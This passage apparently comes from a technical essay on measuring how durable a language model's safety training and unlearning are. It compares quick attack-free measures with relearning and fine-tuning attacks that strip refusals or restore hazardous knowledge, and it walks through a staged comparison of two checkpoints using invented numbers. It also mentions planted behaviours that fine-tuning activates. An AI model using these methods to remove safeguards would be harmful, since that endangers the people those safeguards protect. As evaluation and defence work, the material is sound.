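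The clearest advantage of attack-free measures is speed. On one graphics card, FRAG takes 25 seconds for a model with a billion weights and about 4 minutes for one with 14 billion. The shortest relearning attack that Chen and colleagues ran takes about 30 minutes for the smaller model and over an hour for the larger. The gap is wider for a proper search, since the 321 runs that TamperBench makes per model would take 160 hours at 30 minutes each. Scoring the results also takes time. Zloczower and colleagues' 84 runs, with 21 checkpoints each and 1,000 harmful requests per checkpoint, produce about 1.8 million replies.

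That comparison leaves out the retain-only model that J-Access needs. For knowledge from pretraining, training that model could take far more compute than the attack J-Access was meant to replace.

Attack-free measures are also safer to run. Computing a harmful gradient requires harmful answers, but the tester never applies the update, so the test doesn't create a dangerous model. A developer can also measure every checkpoint during training and notice a sudden change, which would be impractical with full attacks.

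The faster a score is to compute, the easier it is to game, even without bad intentions. A developer who can score a model in 25 seconds can score hundreds of versions and release the best. Some of that version's advantage will be luck or a quirk of the measure. The J-Access experiment also shows that training directly on a score can lower it while making recovery worse. An outside auditor can reduce the problem by choosing the measure after the developer has finalized the weights.

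On present evidence, evaluators can use attack-free measures to decide the order and number of attacks, but not to justify skipping them. Attacks can't fully replace these measures either. A few hours of attacks on a model whose weights have an unusual scale may give a misleading result that a quick inspection of the weights would have prevented.

### A staged comparison of two checkpoints

A developer could combine the two approaches when comparing an old checkpoint with a new one. Researchers have tested some parts of the sequence proposed below, but nobody appears to have tested the whole. The numbers in the example are invented.

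The developer first checks that the two checkpoints' outputs match. Suppose both comply with about 2% of 1,000 harmful requests and score within a point of each other on general knowledge. The developer also compares how much more probable a refusal is than a compliant answer under each model, since two models with the same 2% compliance rate can differ greatly on this measure. Before going further, the developer writes down the attacks, the threshold for success and the largest budget.

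The developer inspects the weights by comparing the norms of the query and key matrices and looking for unusually large singular values or added layers. For example, suppose that in one attention layer of the new checkpoint, the query matrix has norm 80 and the key matrix has norm 5. Multiplying the first by 1/4 and the second by 4 gives both a norm of 20 and leaves the outputs unchanged. Doing this throughout both checkpoints removes one accidental difference in how fast they learn. It doesn't necessarily produce the fastest-learning copy of either, so the later attacks should still try several scales.

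The developer measures the harmful gradient and the curvature of each model on the balanced weights, using the same requests and answers. If the new checkpoint's squared gradient is 50% larger and its curvature is about the same, that is only a reason to attack the new checkpoint first. At this stage the developer can also add random noise of several strengths to both models, which may expose a planted behaviour. If the weights from before unlearning are available, the developer can add FRAG or the Unlearning Depth Score with little extra effort.

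**The developer then briefly fine-tunes both checkpoints on harmless data.** Each checkpoint trains on the same data for a few hundred steps, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, using five seeds per method, for a total of 20 runs. This tests directly for accidental erosion and can also reveal fine-tuning-activated behaviours like those that Gloaguen and colleagues planted. Suppose full fine-tuning raises compliance to 12% in the old checkpoint and 31% in the new one, and seeds differ by up to 9 points. The new checkpoint is then worse for customers who train it that way, regardless of the results of the harmful attacks, and the developer may decide to fix it before going on. The fine-tuned copies need the same security as attacked ones, because harmless training can restore dangerous knowledge.

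If the benign runs show no clear difference, or once the developer has fixed a difference they revealed, the developer runs the full attacks on both models, starting with the checkpoint that looked weaker. The search is the same for both and covers learning rates, optimisers, trainable weights, data and several query-key scales. The developer repeats the best settings with new seeds and tests any attack that works on one checkpoint against the other. The developer records the step at which each model first crosses the threshold while keeping most of its general ability.

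Suppose the old checkpoint crosses the threshold after 90 training steps and the new one hasn't after 1,000. The developer doubles the budget and also tries attacks that need no training. If the new checkpoint still stays below the threshold, the developer can report that it withstood 2,000 training steps and the training-free attacks, while the old one failed after 90 steps. If instead the new checkpoint crosses after 60 steps and the old one after 90, the old one is more durable, but an attacker could remove the safety behaviour from either in minutes. Knowing which is more durable then doesn't help the developer decide whether to release any version of the model.
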